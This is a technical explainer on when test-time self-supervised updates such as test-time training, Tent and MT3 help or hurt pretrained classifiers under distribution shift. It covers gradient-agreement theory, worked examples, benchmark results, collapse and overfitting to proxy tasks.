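# Stability of test-time self-supervised updates: when learning from unlabelled test inputs helps a pretrained model and when it damages it

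## What is a test-time self-supervised update, and when does one count as harmful?

A test-time self-supervised update changes the weights of a trained model while people are using it, without labels, the correct answers that a person would normally attach to training examples. Ordinarily, a developer trains a neural network once and then freezes it, so it uses the same weights for every input. With test-time updates, the model takes a few more training steps on the current input or a small batch of inputs, then uses the changed weights to answer this input or later ones. Because there are no labels, the training signal has to come from the input or from the model's own output.

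The current line of work goes back to *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which trained an image classifier on each test picture before classifying that picture. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows the idea into video, speech, language models and robotics. Results have been uneven throughout. An update that restores accuracy on foggy photographs can turn a right answer into a wrong one on other pictures.

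### Distribution shift

The usual reason for updating a model at test time is distribution shift, a difference between its training data and the data it receives in use. For example, a classifier trained on clear daylight photographs might be used behind a windscreen in winter, where fog and frost change the pixels but not the correct labels. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) calls this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the rule linking input to label stays the same. Most test-time methods address this kind of shift.

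Shift can also be too slight to see. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Other researchers later built a new test set for it, CIFAR-10.1, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. People notice no difference between the two, but the plain classifier that Sun and colleagues trained got 8.9% of the original test pictures wrong and 17.4% of the new ones.

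For controlled experiments, most researchers use the corruption benchmarks from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). One of these, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. There are three types of noise, four of blur, four weather-like effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects such as pixelation. Most imitate everyday problems, such as Gaussian noise in low light or motion blur when the camera moves quickly. Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, so that the score reflects how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen.

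Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a standard classifier, trained only on clean CIFAR-10, on all 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Averaged over the 15 corruption types, its accuracy fell from 86.9% at severity 1 to 56.5% at severity 5. The usual protocol applies the same corruption at the same severity to thousands of consecutive images, but few real cameras produce such a stream.

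### Test-time training

An image classifier has two parts. The encoder, which makes up most of its layers, turns pixels into features, lists of numbers that record whatever patterns proved useful in training. The head, the last layer or layers, turns the features into a probability for each class. Training adjusts the weights in both parts by gradient steps. A loss function gives a number that is large when the output is bad, the gradient is the direction in which a change of weights would raise that number fastest, and a gradient step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

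θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ denotes the weights, L the loss and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. In ordinary training L compares the output with a label, but test-time methods need a loss that doesn't use labels.

Sun and colleagues used a proxy task, meaning a task other than the one the user cares about. A program rotates a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. The chosen angle serves as the label, so nobody has to label the picture by hand. The whole procedure, which they call test-time training, runs as follows.

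1. Before deployment, the developer builds a Y-shaped network: one encoder with two heads on top. One head does the main task, naming the object. The other predicts the rotation.
2. The developer trains everything together on labelled pictures, adding the loss of the main task to the loss of the rotation task. Both heads thus come to rely on the same features.
3. When a test picture arrives, the program makes randomly cropped and flipped copies of it, computes the rotation loss on them, and takes ten gradient steps on the encoder. The main head does not change.
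4. The picture goes through the changed encoder and the old main head, and out comes the answer.
5. The program throws the changed weights away and restores the original ones for the next picture.

The procedure assumes that an encoder that has just become better at predicting the orientation of a foggy photo of a dog will also give the main head better features for recognising the dog. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the update lowered the error for all 15 corruptions compared with the same jointly trained network left frozen. It also lowered the error on clean images by 0.2 percentage points.

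When Sun and colleagues ran their CIFAR-10 model on video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% and on ships from 66.7% to 77.8%, but accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Many of the airplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane against an empty sky often looks plausible at any angle. The rotation task is either trivial or unanswerable on such images, so the updates teach the encoder nothing about airplanes.

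### Normalisation layers and Tent

The second basic procedure changes far fewer weights, all of them in parts of the network called normalisation layers. Such a layer keeps the values that flow through the network on a common scale. It subtracts a mean μ from each value and divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

output = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

The mean and variance are the layer's normalisation statistics, and the scale and shift are its affine parameters. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) shows that the common kinds of normalisation layer share this formula and differ in which values they average over. In an image network, the features come in channels, each a small map of where some pattern occurs in the picture. The table uses a batch of 32 pictures as an example, each with 64 channels of 8 × 8 positions.

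| Layer | Values that share one mean and variance | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | one channel, across all pictures in the batch | 2,048 |
| Layer normalisation | all channels of a single picture | 4,096 |
| Group normalisation (32 groups) | a few neighbouring channels of a single picture | 128 |

Only batch normalisation lets the other pictures in a batch affect the result for a given picture. That would be awkward in use, so after training developers normally replace the batch's statistics with averages stored from the training data. These averages describe clean pictures and no longer fit under a shift. Sun and colleagues used group normalisation instead, because a batch made of copies of one picture gives poor batch statistics.

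Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, turned the layers to account. Their method, Tent, starts from a finished classifier and leaves its training alone, so it needs no second head and no proxy task. Its loss is the entropy of the model's own predictions, a measure of how undecided they are:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over the classes c, and p(c) is the probability the model gives to each. With ten classes, a model that gives every class 10% has an entropy of about 2.30 (using natural logarithms). One that gives a single class 90% and spreads the rest evenly has about 0.55, and complete certainty gives zero. Entropy minimisation therefore pushes a model to become more confident. The argument for this is that, on corrupted pictures, predictions with lower entropy were more often right. Tent works batch by batch.

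1. The program discards the normalisation statistics stored from training.
2. A batch of test pictures arrives, and each normalisation layer computes its mean and variance from that batch.
3. The model makes its predictions, and the user receives them.
4. The program averages the entropy of those predictions and takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts, which make up less than 1% of the weights. Everything else stays fixed.
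5. The next batch meets the new scales and shifts.

Tent needs a batch because it could trivially reduce the entropy of a single prediction by putting all the probability on whichever class is already most likely. It counters this by making many predictions share the same few parameters.

On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Tent cut the error from 40.8% to 14.3% when it went through the test set before predicting. New statistics alone, without any gradient step, cut it to 17.3%. Guha Majumdar and Saha, who predicted as the batches came in, found a similar split. Over all 75 conditions, new statistics gained 12.2 percentage points on average and Tent gained 13.3. Most of the gain that people credit to entropy minimisation on these benchmarks therefore comes from step 2, which involves no learning. When Tent does damage, either the statistics or the gradient step may be the cause.

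### Other self-supervised losses

Rotation and entropy are two of many possible signals. The main kinds are these:

- A proxy task has the model answer a made-up question about the input, such as how far a program has turned it.
- Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and trains the model to fill it in. Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, hide 75% of the patches of each test picture and penalise the squared error in the pixels that the model restores.
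- A contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered copies of one picture and pushes apart those of different pictures. A successor to test-time training called TTT++ works this way.
- Entropy minimisation rewards confident predictions on the main task itself.
- Next-token prediction, the loss on which developers pretrain language models, penalises the model for giving low probability to each next piece of a text. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026) a language-model agent takes such steps during a task, either on its own latest message or on the latest response from its environment.

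Unlike the other losses on the list, entropy depends on the model's answer to the main task. It is therefore always relevant to that task, but an error in the answer also directly enters the training signal. The other losses take their targets from the data, so a wrong answer on the main task does not corrupt those targets, except for the agent that trains on its own messages. However, reducing these losses may have little to do with improving on the main task, as with the airplanes.

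### Episodic and online updates

An episodic update lasts only for the prediction it was made for. Standard test-time training is episodic, and so is the method of Gandelsman and colleagues, who restore the encoder after every picture. An online update is kept, so the next input starts from the changed weights. Tent normally works this way. Sun and colleagues also tried online updates, taking one gradient step per picture instead of the episodic version's ten, and the gains on the corruption benchmarks were often larger.

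How long an update lasts is separate from how many inputs are used to compute it. Tent computes each step from a batch, but an experimenter may reset the model after every batch, after every type of corruption, or never. Published experiments called "online" differ in when the model is reset. Guha Majumdar and Saha, for instance, kept Tent's changes through the 10,000 pictures of one corruption at one severity, then went back to a fresh copy of the source model, which is the pretrained model before any test-time update. Resetting limits how much damage can build up, and an average over such runs cannot show what would happen over months of use.

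### What counts as harm

An update is harmful when the updated model does worse than the source model on the same inputs. To check this, researchers run both models on the same test data and compare their answers with labels that neither model saw. For test-time training, the source model is the Y-shaped network after joint training, because joint training helps by itself. It lowered the error of Sun and colleagues' classifier on clean CIFAR-10 from 8.9% to 8.1% before any test-time step. If researchers instead used a classifier trained without the rotation head as the baseline, they would credit the update with gains from joint training and could miss a loss from the update.

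Whether an update counts as harmful also depends on the size of the group averaged over. Tent gained 13.3 points on average in Guha Majumdar and Saha's experiments, but it and the two other methods they tested each did worse than the source model on six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the source model was already right about 90% of the time or more and the update had almost nothing to correct.

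An update can leave the average score almost unchanged while making most individual cases worse. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated a model that outlines the heart in MRI scans, using 230 cases from a make of scanner absent from its training data and resetting the weights for each case. They scored the outlines by Dice, which measures overlap with an expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change was only +0.00006, but 58.7% of the cases got worse, offset by somewhat larger gains on the others. That percentage counts any drop in overlap, however small, so it does not mean that most patients received a noticeably worse outline. Within the scans, 17.7% of the area where the outline had changed after four update steps lay in regions that contained more errors than before.

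Harm takes three forms. In the simplest, update steps on an input turn the model's correct prediction for that input into a wrong one. Gandelsman and colleagues found that rotation-based training reduced the number of correctly classified images in ImageNet classes that people usually photograph from above, where no orientation looks more natural than another. Masked reconstruction, with a different and stronger network, increased the number for the same classes. An episodic update can cause only this first form of harm, because the update is discarded after the prediction.

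Online updates can also damage the answers to later inputs. A step on an odd picture may leave the answer to that picture unchanged and still worsen the answers to the next hundred. Tent's gradient step can do harm only in this way, because the user already has the current batch's predictions before the step, though the new statistics do affect that batch. In an early case of lasting damage from the Tent experiments, a model trained on handwritten digits got 71.3% of photographed house numbers wrong before Tent adapted it to those photographs and 79.8% wrong afterwards. Niu and colleagues describe two causes of such damage over a long stream: forgetting, in which new data overwrite weights that the model still needs, and error accumulation, in which wrong predictions shape the updates that produce the next predictions.

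Collapse is the extreme case, in which the updated model gives nearly the same answer to every input. With ten equally common classes, accuracy falls to about 10%, however good the source model was. Entropy minimisation can cause collapse because a model that assigns all its probability to "frog" for every picture has an entropy of zero. Collapse is not inevitable, though. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran Tent through 256 consecutive batches of severely corrupted pictures, switching between six corruptions without ever resetting the weights, and saw no sign of it.

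## When does a step on a self-supervised loss also help the main task?

A test-time step lowers the self-supervised loss, but the user cares about the main-task loss, which nobody can compute during use. Both losses depend on the same encoder weights, so the step can also raise or lower the main-task loss. According to Sun and colleagues, the step lowers it if the gradients of the two losses point in roughly the same direction and the step is short.

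### The condition

For one input and its correct label, let g_m be the gradient of the main loss L_m with respect to the shared weights, and g_s the gradient of the self-supervised loss L_s. Each gradient has one entry per weight, and their inner product ⟨g_m, g_s⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is positive if the angle between the gradients is below 90 degrees, zero at 90 degrees and negative above it. Dividing it by the lengths ‖g_m‖ and ‖g_s‖ gives the cosine of the angle, which lies between −1 and 1.

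Now let the program take one step on the self-supervised loss, θ′ = θ − η g_s. If the main loss had the same slope everywhere, it would change by exactly −η⟨g_m, g_s⟩. Real losses curve, so this slope is a reliable guide only for short steps. The usual way to limit the error is to assume that L_m is β-smooth, which means that when the weights move by some distance, the gradient of L_m changes by at most β times that distance. It follows that

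L_m(θ′) − L_m(θ) ≤ −η⟨g_m, g_s⟩ + (βη²/2)‖g_s‖²

The first term on the right comes from the slope, and the second is the most that curvature can add. Since the second grows with the square of the step size, the first wins when η is small. The right-hand side is below zero, and the main loss is certain to fall, if ⟨g_m, g_s⟩ is positive and

η < 2⟨g_m, g_s⟩ / (β‖g_s‖²)

A step of half this length gives the largest guaranteed drop, cos² · ‖g_m‖²/(2β). A step along the labelled gradient has a cosine of 1, so a self-supervised step with a cosine of 0.1 can guarantee only a hundredth of the drop that a label would have allowed. If the inner product is negative, a short step raises the main loss.

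Theorem 1 of Sun and colleagues assumes that, for every input and label, the main loss is differentiable, convex and β-smooth in the weights, and both gradients have norm at most G. Then, for every input on which ⟨g_m, g_s⟩ exceeds a positive number ε, one self-supervised step of size η = ε/(βG²) strictly lowers the main loss on that input. The proof finds the best step size, then uses convexity to show that a shorter step in the same direction also helps. The inequality above gives the same result without convexity, which the loss of a deep network lacks, and shows that the loss drops by at least ε²/(2βG²).

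The theorem has limited practical use. Checking its condition requires g_m, which depends on the missing label. The values of β, G and ε are also unknown for a real network, so the theorem cannot be used to set the learning rate. Even when the condition holds, the theorem concerns the loss, which can fall without changing the answer. Niu and colleagues call it a local sufficient condition and note that no universal guarantee exists for test-time adaptation. Stronger results cover only special cases, such as linear denoising when the amount of noise changes between training and use.

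### A worked example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the condition with a two-layer linear network small enough to work through by hand. The encoder is a matrix A that turns the input x into features Ax. The main head v and the self-supervised head w each turn the features into one number, v·Ax and w·Ax. Each loss is half the squared difference between the prediction and its target. A test-time step changes only A:

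A′ = A + η · (self-supervised error) · w · x

where the error is the target minus the prediction.

Let x = 1, A = (1, 0), v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The main prediction is 1 and the self-supervised prediction is 0.6. If the targets are 2 and 1.6, both predictions are too low by 1, and both losses are 0.5. A step on the self-supervised loss with η = 0.5 moves the features from (1, 0) to (1.3, 0.4). The main prediction rises to 1.3, which reduces its error to 0.7 and its loss to 0.245, although the step did not use the main target.

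The table repeats the calculation with other errors and one other step size.

| Case | Main error | Self-supervised error | η | Main loss before | Main loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both predictions too low | +1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.245 |
| Self-supervised prediction too high | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.845 |
| Main prediction already correct | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.045 |
| Main prediction nearly correct | +0.1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
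| Both too low, long step | +1 | +1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.98 |

In this network the inner product of the gradients equals the main error times the self-supervised error times v·w times x². It is positive when the errors have the same sign and the two heads weight the features similarly (v·w > 0). Here v·w is 0.6. In the second row the heads are unchanged but the errors have opposite signs, so the step pushes the main prediction further from its target.

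In the third row the main prediction is right before the update, so g_m is zero and the slope term vanishes. That leaves the curvature term, which can only raise the loss. This fits the experiments of Guha Majumdar and Saha, where updates did worse than the source model mostly on mild corruptions.

In the fourth row the gradients agree but the loss still rises, because the step corrects an error of 0.1 by 0.3 and leaves an error of −0.2. With a self-supervised error of 1, a step in this example helps only if η is below 3.33 times the main error. The limit is therefore 3.33 when the main error is 1, so the step of 4 in the last row overshoots, and 0.33 when the main error is 0.1, so a step of 0.5 is too long. The ideal step size, which would bring the main loss to zero in one step, is 1.67 times the main error, so nobody can compute it without the label. A fixed learning rate that suits badly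 corrupted pictures may therefore be too large for easy ones.

### The test on corrupted pictures

The 2020 experiments used deep nonlinear networks, with 26 layers for CIFAR-10 and 18 for ImageNet. The table shows the 26-layer network's error rates on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with the average over all 15 corruptions in the first row. The baseline for the updates is the jointly trained network, kept frozen.

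| Error (%) | Trained without rotation | Joint training, frozen | Episodic updates | Online updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | 34.6 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 20.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.6 | 25.8 |
| Pixelation | 55.8 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 18.1 |
| Brightness | 13.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| Clean pictures | 8.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 |

Episodic updates removed about 2 points of error on average, and online updates removed about 13, with the advantage of learning from thousands of earlier images with the same corruption. The pattern was similar under fog on ImageNet-C, where accuracy rose from 17.0% for the frozen network to 20.0% with episodic updates and 47.6% with online updates. Under glass blur nothing helped, and accuracy stayed between 6.6% and 6.8%.

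At the lowest severity, where the frozen network made few mistakes, online updates sometimes raised the error, from 8.2% to 8.5% under defocus blur and from 8.1% to 8.3% under brightness. These increases are small, but they are in the direction the worked example predicts for a model that is already nearly right.

Sun and colleagues tested this condition on all 75 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. For each version, they computed the inner product of the main-task and self-supervised gradients on the shared encoder, averaged over the test set, and compared it with the improvement in error. The updates helped more on test sets where the gradients agreed more, with a correlation of 0.93 for episodic updates and 0.89 for online updates.

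This is good evidence that agreement matters in a deep network, but it is weaker than it looks from the two numbers. Each point is an average over a whole test set, so the correlation does not show how well agreement predicts the outcome for a single image. The raw inner product also grows with the lengths of the gradients, not just their agreement. Heavy corruption tends to lengthen the gradient of the main loss and leaves more errors to correct, so some of the correlation may reflect how badly the frozen model was doing. Plotting cosines would have separated agreement from gradient length.

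On the airplane frames, the proxy task supplies no useful direction. Where the angle is obvious, the rotation loss is already close to zero, so g_s is short and the features hardly move. Where the angle is impossible to tell, g_s may be long, but there is no reason to expect it to point towards better recognition. Sun and colleagues concluded that the proxy task has to be both well defined and non-trivial. Their explanation does not cover every failure, though. Accuracy on cars also stayed at 42.6%, even though a photograph of a car normally shows which way is up.

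Gains on the full set of video clips were modest. With an ImageNet model and 30 classes, episodic updates raised accuracy from 63.5% to 63.8%, about three more clips out of 1,109, and online updates raised it to 64.3%. On CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set with no visible shift, episodic updates cut the error from 16.7% to 15.9%.

### Training a network so that the gradients agree

Developers can't check agreement during use, so they try to build it in beforehand. Joint training does this only indirectly. It minimises the sum L_m + L_s over the training data. Once it has converged, the average gradient of that sum on the shared weights is zero, so the average gradients of the two losses are either both zero or exactly opposite. Agreement on a foggy test picture is therefore a by-product of the two heads learning to use the same features, and it is not guaranteed.

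*MT3* (Bartler, Bühler and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a self-supervised loss that is good for training features is not always good for updating them at test time. The paper replaced rotation prediction with a loss based on BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), a self-supervised method in which a network looks at one altered copy of a picture and predicts the features of another. Joint training with this loss gave a strong classifier, with an average accuracy of 74.0% on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, but one test-time step on each picture lowered the average to 73.5%. Accuracy fell on 9 of the 15 corruptions, including a drop of almost 3 points on pixelated pictures. Ten steps lowered accuracy further.

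Their remedy, MT3, uses meta-learning, which optimises a model for how well it performs after a little more learning. Training runs in two nested loops.

1. The program takes a small batch of labelled training pictures and applies the same random disturbance to all of them, such as blur, noise or a change of brightness. This imitates a distribution shift.
2. In the inner loop, it makes a copy of the network and takes one gradient step on the self-supervised loss, without looking at the labels. This is the step that the model will later take at test time.
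3. In the outer loop, it measures how well the changed copy classifies the pictures, now using the labels, and adds a small multiple of the self-supervised loss.
4. It then adjusts the original weights so that the copy would have done better. To do so it has to differentiate through the inner step.
5. At test time, the network takes one inner step on altered copies of the test picture, answers, and goes back to its original weights.

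A short expansion shows how this relates to agreement. For a small inner step α,

L_m(θ − α g_s) ≈ L_m(θ) − α⟨g_m, g_s⟩

The outer loop minimizes the left-hand side, so it both lowers the main loss and raises the inner product. Joint training has no term that raises the inner product. In practice the inner step is not tiny and the outer loop also accounts for curvature, so MT3 also fits the weights to the particular step size it will use.

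The single step raised MT3's average accuracy from 71.4% to 75.6% and helped on all 15 corruptions. This gain of 4.2 points is larger than the 2.3 points from ten rotation steps in the 2020 experiments. But before its step, the meta-trained network was 2.6 points worse than the frozen network from joint training, so a developer who chose MT3 over the frozen network would gain only 1.6 points on average. The frozen network was still more accurate under some corruptions, including Gaussian noise (71.7% against 69.9%).

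On CIFAR-100-C, the self-supervised step raised MT3's accuracy from 39.3% to 40.3% and lowered the jointly trained network's from 39.4% to 39.1%. Meta-learning again made the step helpful, but the updated MT3 beat the frozen jointly trained network by less than one point. Bartler and colleagues warn that some of the simulated disturbances resemble the test corruptions, which inflates the results for noise and brightness. This affects both methods, because joint training used the same disturbances.

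In *CTA*, Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) worry that training one encoder on two tasks makes the tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions (gradient interference). They argue that under a severe shift, a misaligned update can move the features further from what the main head needs. They therefore train two encoders separately on the same source data, one on labels and the other on a contrastive loss. They then freeze the supervised encoder and train the contrastive one to produce matching features for the same image. The contrastive encoder can then feed the supervised encoder's classifier directly, and at test time it takes steps on the contrastive loss it was first trained on.

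With a 50-layer network, the aligned encoder scored between 69.6% and 71.7% on severe CIFAR-10-C before any update, depending on a training setting, against 66.0% for the supervised network. After updates in batches of 128, it reached 87.4%. TTT++, which uses the same contrastive loss on a jointly trained encoder, reached 81.5%. The comparison suggests that how a developer links the two tasks matters as much as the choice of self-supervised loss. Better gradient agreement may explain the difference, but accuracy alone cannot separate its effect from other differences between the two training schemes. On the harder TinyImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, the aligned encoder was slightly less accurate than the supervised network before updating (24.7% at best against 25.5%).

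### Losses that depend on the model's own answer

Methods like Tent skip the second head and minimise the entropy of the main predictions. Whether the gradients agree then depends mostly on whether the model is right. Consider two classes, and let p be the probability that the model gives to its preferred class. The gradient of the entropy is −log(p/(1−p)) ∇p. The gradient of the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is −∇p/p if the preferred class is correct and +∇p/(1−p) if it is wrong. Hence

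- for a correct answer, ⟨g_m, g_s⟩ = (1/p) · log(p/(1−p)) · ‖∇p‖²
- for a wrong answer, ⟨g_m, g_s⟩ = −(1/(1−p)) · log(p/(1−p)) · ‖∇p‖²

At p = 0.9 these come to about +2.4 times ‖∇p‖² when the prediction is correct and −22 times ‖∇p‖² when it is wrong. The entropy update is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the label, but it raises the main loss on a confident mistake about nine times as much as it lowers the loss on an equally confident correct answer. At p = 0.5 the entropy gradient is zero, so the update has no effect.

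Measurements on real networks support this. In *On the Interaction Between Model Compression and Test-Time Adaptation*, Corti, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine between the gradient of a test-time loss and the gradient that labels would have given. They averaged both gradients over the test images and included only the weights that the method can change. They were studying compression, which makes a network smaller by removing or merging parts of it, so most of their networks had lost some channels.

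On ImageNet-C, the cosine between the test-time and labelled gradients of a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights was negative when only 1% of its channels were removed. The model was updated with SAR, a form of entropy minimisation that skips images on which the model is uncertain. The test-time gradient was also longer than the labelled one, so the updates were large as well as misdirected. When Corti and colleagues used the labels to remove the confident wrong predictions that SAR had let through, the cosine rose to about +0.9. This identifies those predictions as the cause, although the formulas above predict a high cosine once only correct predictions remain. The filter can't be used in deployment because it needs the labels.

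The same paper also reports results for a larger model, a vision transformer with 86 million weights. Its test-time loss was a consistency loss, which penalises the model if its predictions for a picture and an altered copy differ. On ImageNet-C, the cosine was weakly positive at every level of compression when the compression method used data to choose what to remove. When the method used only the weights, the cosine varied a good deal between corruptions and was sometimes negative. The two models differ in both architecture and loss, so the comparison does not show that consistency losses are safer in general.

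Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, measured agreement for Tent by dividing the inner product of the entropy and cross-entropy gradients by the squared length of the cross-entropy gradient. The ratio was positive on average for CIFAR-10-C (0.066), CIFAR-100-C (0.705) and ImageNet-C (0.171), and Tent improved accuracy on every corruption in all three. On ImageNet-C, they therefore found agreement where Corti and colleagues found conflict. The two papers used different versions of entropy minimisation, and Corti and colleagues worked with slightly compressed networks whose normalisation statistics they had re-estimated from training data. Any of these differences might explain the opposite signs.

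The ratio is a poor predictor of the size of the gain. CIFAR-10-C had by far the lowest ratio and improved the most, by 23 points, while CIFAR-100-C had a ratio ten times as high and improved by 14. One reason may be that Tent also recomputes the normalisation statistics, which helps even without a gradient step.

The relation was clearer within a single dataset. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the ImageNet-C stream so that neighbouring pictures tended to belong to the same class, as they would in a video. In a well-mixed stream, the ratio was 0.171 and Tent gained 14.7 points. With moderate clustering, the ratio fell to 0.090 and the gain to 3.6 points, and Tent helped on 12 of the 15 corruptions. With very strong clustering, the ratio fell to −0.028 and Tent lost 12.7 points, doing worse on all 15. However, clustering also distorts the normalisation statistics, which may have caused both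 the bad gradients and the loss of accuracy.

*Learning from Another Angle* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) revives rotation prediction for four vision-language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, none of which had undergone joint training. For each test question, the method rotates the picture by a known angle, shows the model both versions, and trains it to state the direction and size of the rotation in words. This training takes eight gradient steps on LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices attached to the frozen network. The model then answers the original question about the unrotated picture.

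Scores went up for all four models on all five benchmarks, but mostly by very little. On MMVet, a test of open-ended questions about pictures, the gains were 0.7, 0.6, 2.0 and 0.1 points. On the three other benchmarks that score out of 100, no gain reached one point. As evidence that the gradients agree, Liu and colleagues plotted the loss surface around the weights for one MMVet question. The surface after rotation training looked much like the surface after training on the correct answer, and both looked different from that of the original model. A visual comparison for a single question is weak evidence of how often the gradients agree. The consistent small gains are better evidence that rotation can still help without joint training, at least for models whose pretraining has already taught them a lot about scene layout.

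### From one step to many

The condition of Sun and colleagues covers one step from one set of weights. Online methods take thousands, and the gradients change as the weights move. Zhou and colleagues therefore assume agreement throughout a neighbourhood of the source model:

⟨g_s, g_m⟩ ≥ α‖g_m‖² − ζ

Here g_s and g_m are gradients averaged over the current data distribution, α measures how strongly they agree, and ζ is the slack allowed in that agreement. When the main loss is far from its minimum, g_m is large and the first term dominates. Close to the minimum, g_m is small and ζ may allow the gradients to conflict, so the assumption does not guarantee that a step will help a model that is already nearly right.

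Under further assumptions about the shape of both losses, they bound the expected excess loss after t steps, meaning the gap between the current main loss and the main loss at the point where the self-supervised loss is lowest:

excess after t steps ≤ (1 − 2ηαμ)^(t−1) · (initial excess) + ζ/(2αμ) + noise

The constant μ describes how steeply the losses rise away from their minima. The first term shrinks with every step, and the noise term shrinks with a smaller learning rate or larger batches. The middle term does not depend on t or η, so it is a floor that more steps cannot lower. Weak agreement raises that floor and slows the approach to it.

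A simulation with a single weight shows how much weak agreement between the gradients slows recovery. The best value of the weight jumps from 0 to 3, and the program follows a noisy gradient that only partly agrees with the true one, with α measuring the agreement. Averaged over 100 runs, recovery took 4 steps with α = 0.5, 19 with α = 0.2, 77 with α = 0.1 and 322 with α = 0.05. Halving α roughly quadrupled the time, as the theory predicts. Until recovery was complete, users would be getting answers from a model that had not fully adapted.

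The simulation keeps α constant, and the theory assumes that the weights stay in the neighbourhood where agreement holds. Plain online updating does nothing to keep them there.

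## How can fitting the self-supervised task spoil useful features?

Once the weights leave the region where the two gradients agree, further steps can keep lowering the self-supervised loss while the answers get worse. One cause is that the encoder fits the proxy task so closely that it loses distinctions the main head needs, a risk that depends on how related the two tasks are. Even with a well-chosen task, the encoder can also fit the peculiarities of the one input it is learning from, such as the noise in a single photograph, because one input is very little data.

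### Overfitting to the proxy task

*TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem by drawing features as points in a plane. Each point has a colour, red or blue, and a symbol, circle or cross. The main head separates the colours and the proxy head separates the symbols, and both are nearly always right on training data. A large distribution shift then moves the points to another part of the plane, where both heads make many mistakes. Test-time training uses the symbols as labels and moves the points until the proxy head separates circles from crosses again. The loss does not depend on colour, so these updates can also mix red and blue points together, and the main head then makes more mistakes than it did before the update.

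Liu and colleagues reproduced this failure on the two-moons problem, a standard toy dataset whose points form two interlocking crescents. The main task is to predict which crescent a point belongs to, and the proxy task is to predict which side of a fixed straight line it lies on. The line runs between the crescents, so the two labels usually agree, and they agree more often when the gap is wider. A small network with eight units per hidden layer got more than 99% right on both tasks. They then moved and rotated all the points and updated the encoder on the proxy task.

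Across 150 set-ups, plain test-time training worked well under mild shifts, but its benefit shrank quickly as the shifts grew. In one large shift, the network started at 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and the updates moved the boundary between its two answers further from the correct place. A modified version that also keeps the overall distribution of the features fixed reached 93%.

In a real network, the drift is easier to measure than its effect on accuracy. Barbeau and colleagues jointly trained a 50-layer classifier with a contrastive proxy task and updated it for 20 rounds on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The distance between the class centres in its features and the positions its classifier had learned grew from 83.0 to 107.5. The Davies–Bouldin index, which is lower when classes are compact and well separated, rose from 3.22 to 3.43. Both measures describe features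 rather than accuracy, and a classifier can tolerate some drift. When Liu and colleagues updated a similar network on a contrastive loss with no constraint, its average error on CIFAR-10-C was 10.7%, compared with 29.1% without updates.

How much drift the main head can tolerate depends partly on its training. Gandelsman and colleagues compared two ways of adding a classifier to an encoder pretrained on masked reconstruction. Fine-tuning trains the encoder and head together on labels, while probing freezes the encoder and trains only the head. Without test-time updates, the fine-tuned model was better on severely corrupted ImageNet images, with an average accuracy of 34.4% against 32.1% for the probed model. But it worked poorly with test-time training. Their explanation is that fine-tuning gives the encoder features that serve only recognition, and reconstruction steps then remove these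 features although the head relies on them. A probed head can only use features that reconstruction had already produced. With 20 reconstruction steps per image, the probed model reached 43.3%, well above either model without updates.

### How much accuracy can survive

Liu and colleagues proved two results about how accurate the main head can be after the encoder has fitted the proxy task. Both rest on three assumptions.

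1. The main labels and proxy labels have the same joint distribution in training and in use.
2. Some encoder and pair of heads solve both tasks perfectly on the training distribution.
3. After the update, the features have the same distribution as in training, both overall and within each proxy class.

Write P(s) for the frequency of proxy label s and P(m|s) for the probability of main class m given that label. Theorem 1 is a worst-case bound:

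accuracy ≥ Σ_s P(s) · max{0, 2(max_m P(m|s) − 0.5)}

Counting the errors among 100 circles, 90 red and 10 blue, shows where the factor of 2 comes from. By the third assumption, the main head still classifies 90 as red and 10 as blue, as it did in training. In the worst case, the 10 circles it classifies as blue are all red, so it classifies all 10 blue circles as red. That makes 20 errors and 80 correct answers.

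Theorem 2 describes complete overfitting, in which the features carry no information about the main class beyond what the proxy label gives. The accuracy is then exactly

accuracy = Σ_s P(s) Σ_m P(m|s)²

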